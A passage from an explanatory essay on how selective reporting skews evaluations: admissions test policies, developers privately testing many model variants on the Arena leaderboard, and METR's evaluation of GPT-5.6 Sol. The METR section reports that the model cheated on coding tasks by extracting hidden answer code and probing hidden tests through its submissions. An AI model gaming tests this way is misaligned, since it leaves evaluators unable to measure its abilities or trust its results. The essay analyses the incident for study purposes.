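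Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025) found in *Test-Optional College Admissions* that when tests were optional, elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly students from lower-income families and those who were the first in their family to attend college. So the policy may have hurt disadvantaged applicants with high scores while helping those with lower ones. Which effect matters more depends on what kind of students the college wants. If it wants students who will get good grades in college, scores are useful, since at Dartmouth they explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades, compared with 9% for high-school grades.

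Dartmouth and Harvard have since required test scores again, according to SAN's *Colleges’ test-optional policies hurt high-scoring lower-income students*. When scores are required, applicants don't have to guess the policy. Dartmouth could instead have kept scores optional and told applicants how it evaluates scores from schools like theirs.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines these votes into a score for each model, and developers get publicity from a high score. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under false names. Arena tells the developer the results but doesn't publish them.

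Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used this option in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025, including the unnamed models' answers to questions about who had made them. They used these to trace 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private models from universities.

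Unlike Turner's group, Singh and colleagues recovered only the number of attempts. Meta's 27 private scores remain unknown, so the size of any benefit has to be estimated by calculation or from other models.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true level. On Arena's scale, one extra percentage point of wins between well-matched models corresponds to about 7 points. With 1,000 votes, a model's share of wins has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points of score. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is about 6 points of score.

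| Equally good variants tested | Expected height of the best, in standard deviations | Points gained with 1,000 votes each | Points gained with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of noise by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The error margins were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point gap is within the expected noise, as Arena pointed out in its reply. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

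The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer with many variants. In one passage they put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, and in another at about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that the spread between the simulated variants was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for that case, so noise alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. Choosing the best of those isn't a statistical error, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

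However, the variant that voters like best may not be the most capable. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a set of Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that the experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of Arena's own voters, so the gain may be a different size on Arena itself.

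Meta's release also raised the question of whether the public was getting the model that voters had judged, because Meta had listed an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters. More votes for the customized version, however many, would not have helped a reader who mistook its score for the ordinary version's.

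### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, with no option to retract it, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the dispute. Arena does too, because it depends on developers to supply models.

The rules have changed, though not in the way critics most wanted. Arena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it also promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants. This suggests that both sides were partly right about whether the practice was secret. LMArena (2025), as the operator was then called, included the explicit permission in the rules it issued that September.

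Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version of 30 April 2026) still allows all developers to test multiple variants, subject to the system's capacity. Arena shares the results privately and then removes the model, though the developer may withdraw it earlier. The test runs to the end, with a published score, only when the model is already public. A more recent version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

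Arena's main new safeguard is to mark the score of any model that was privately tested before release as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. These votes come after the developer has chosen which variant to release, so that choice doesn't bias them, and they dilute the lucky early votes. If the top-scoring of 27 equally good variants gained 22 points by luck from its first 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the gain to about 7 points, and discarding the old votes would reduce it to zero. Arena originally proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, but the rules don't say how many are enough.

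The 2026 rules also address the Llama 4 problem for models scored on the leaderboard before their official release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

The withheld scores are still unpublished. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address them, because they would help people judge how reliably a developer builds good models. A developer that succeeded once in 27 attempts looks the same on the leaderboard as one that succeeded on its first attempt. New votes correct the displayed model's score but don't reveal the results of the other 26 attempts.

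### When the score depends on how a model passed

An evaluator who sees every attempt may still not know how to count each one. METR, an organization that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

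On some tasks, the model got a passing result without solving the problem in the permitted way. In one, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR (2026) calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with those runs:

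| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the way cheating is counted on a few long tasks like this one can change it a lot.

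None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true, because the model did not need to solve them honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding an answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR says it does not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

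In the 2019 model's terms, a bug that reveals the answer adds a way to convert "unsolved" to "passed". METR could recognize many of these conversions by examining the runs, including the AI model's written reasoning. An evaluator with only a list of passes and failures would have had to accept the highest figure. The definition of cheating covers what the AI model did, not why it did it. METR notes that prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often cheating occurs, so the figures are not evidence that the AI model was trying to mislead its evaluators.

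OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Motives and untried rules

The FDA's files don't show whether a company withheld an unpublished trial or several journals rejected it. Turner and colleagues note that results can influence both what researchers submit and what journals accept. The 27 private models are just as hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues say that developers commonly finish with several candidates, each better at different things, and have to choose one. A developer doing that in good faith would leave the same record as one looking for a lucky score. The motive doesn't affect the principal's error rates, but it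 matters for deciding whether to penalize the agent or repair the rule.

It is also hard to predict from these records what agents would do under a different policy. If Arena published every private score, developers would probably test fewer variants or test them elsewhere. Dartmouth received about 42,000 applications in the two years when it required scores and 57,000 in the two years when they were optional, so a rule about scores may change who applies as well as what they send. Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because more than the policy can change. The trials of newer antidepressants were about three times as large as the older ones, with a median of 440 patients against 148, and a company may find it harder to leave a large trial unpublished. In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers could isolate the effect of publishing a rule because they decided at random who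 saw it. No regulator, college or leaderboard in these cases assigned its rules at random.
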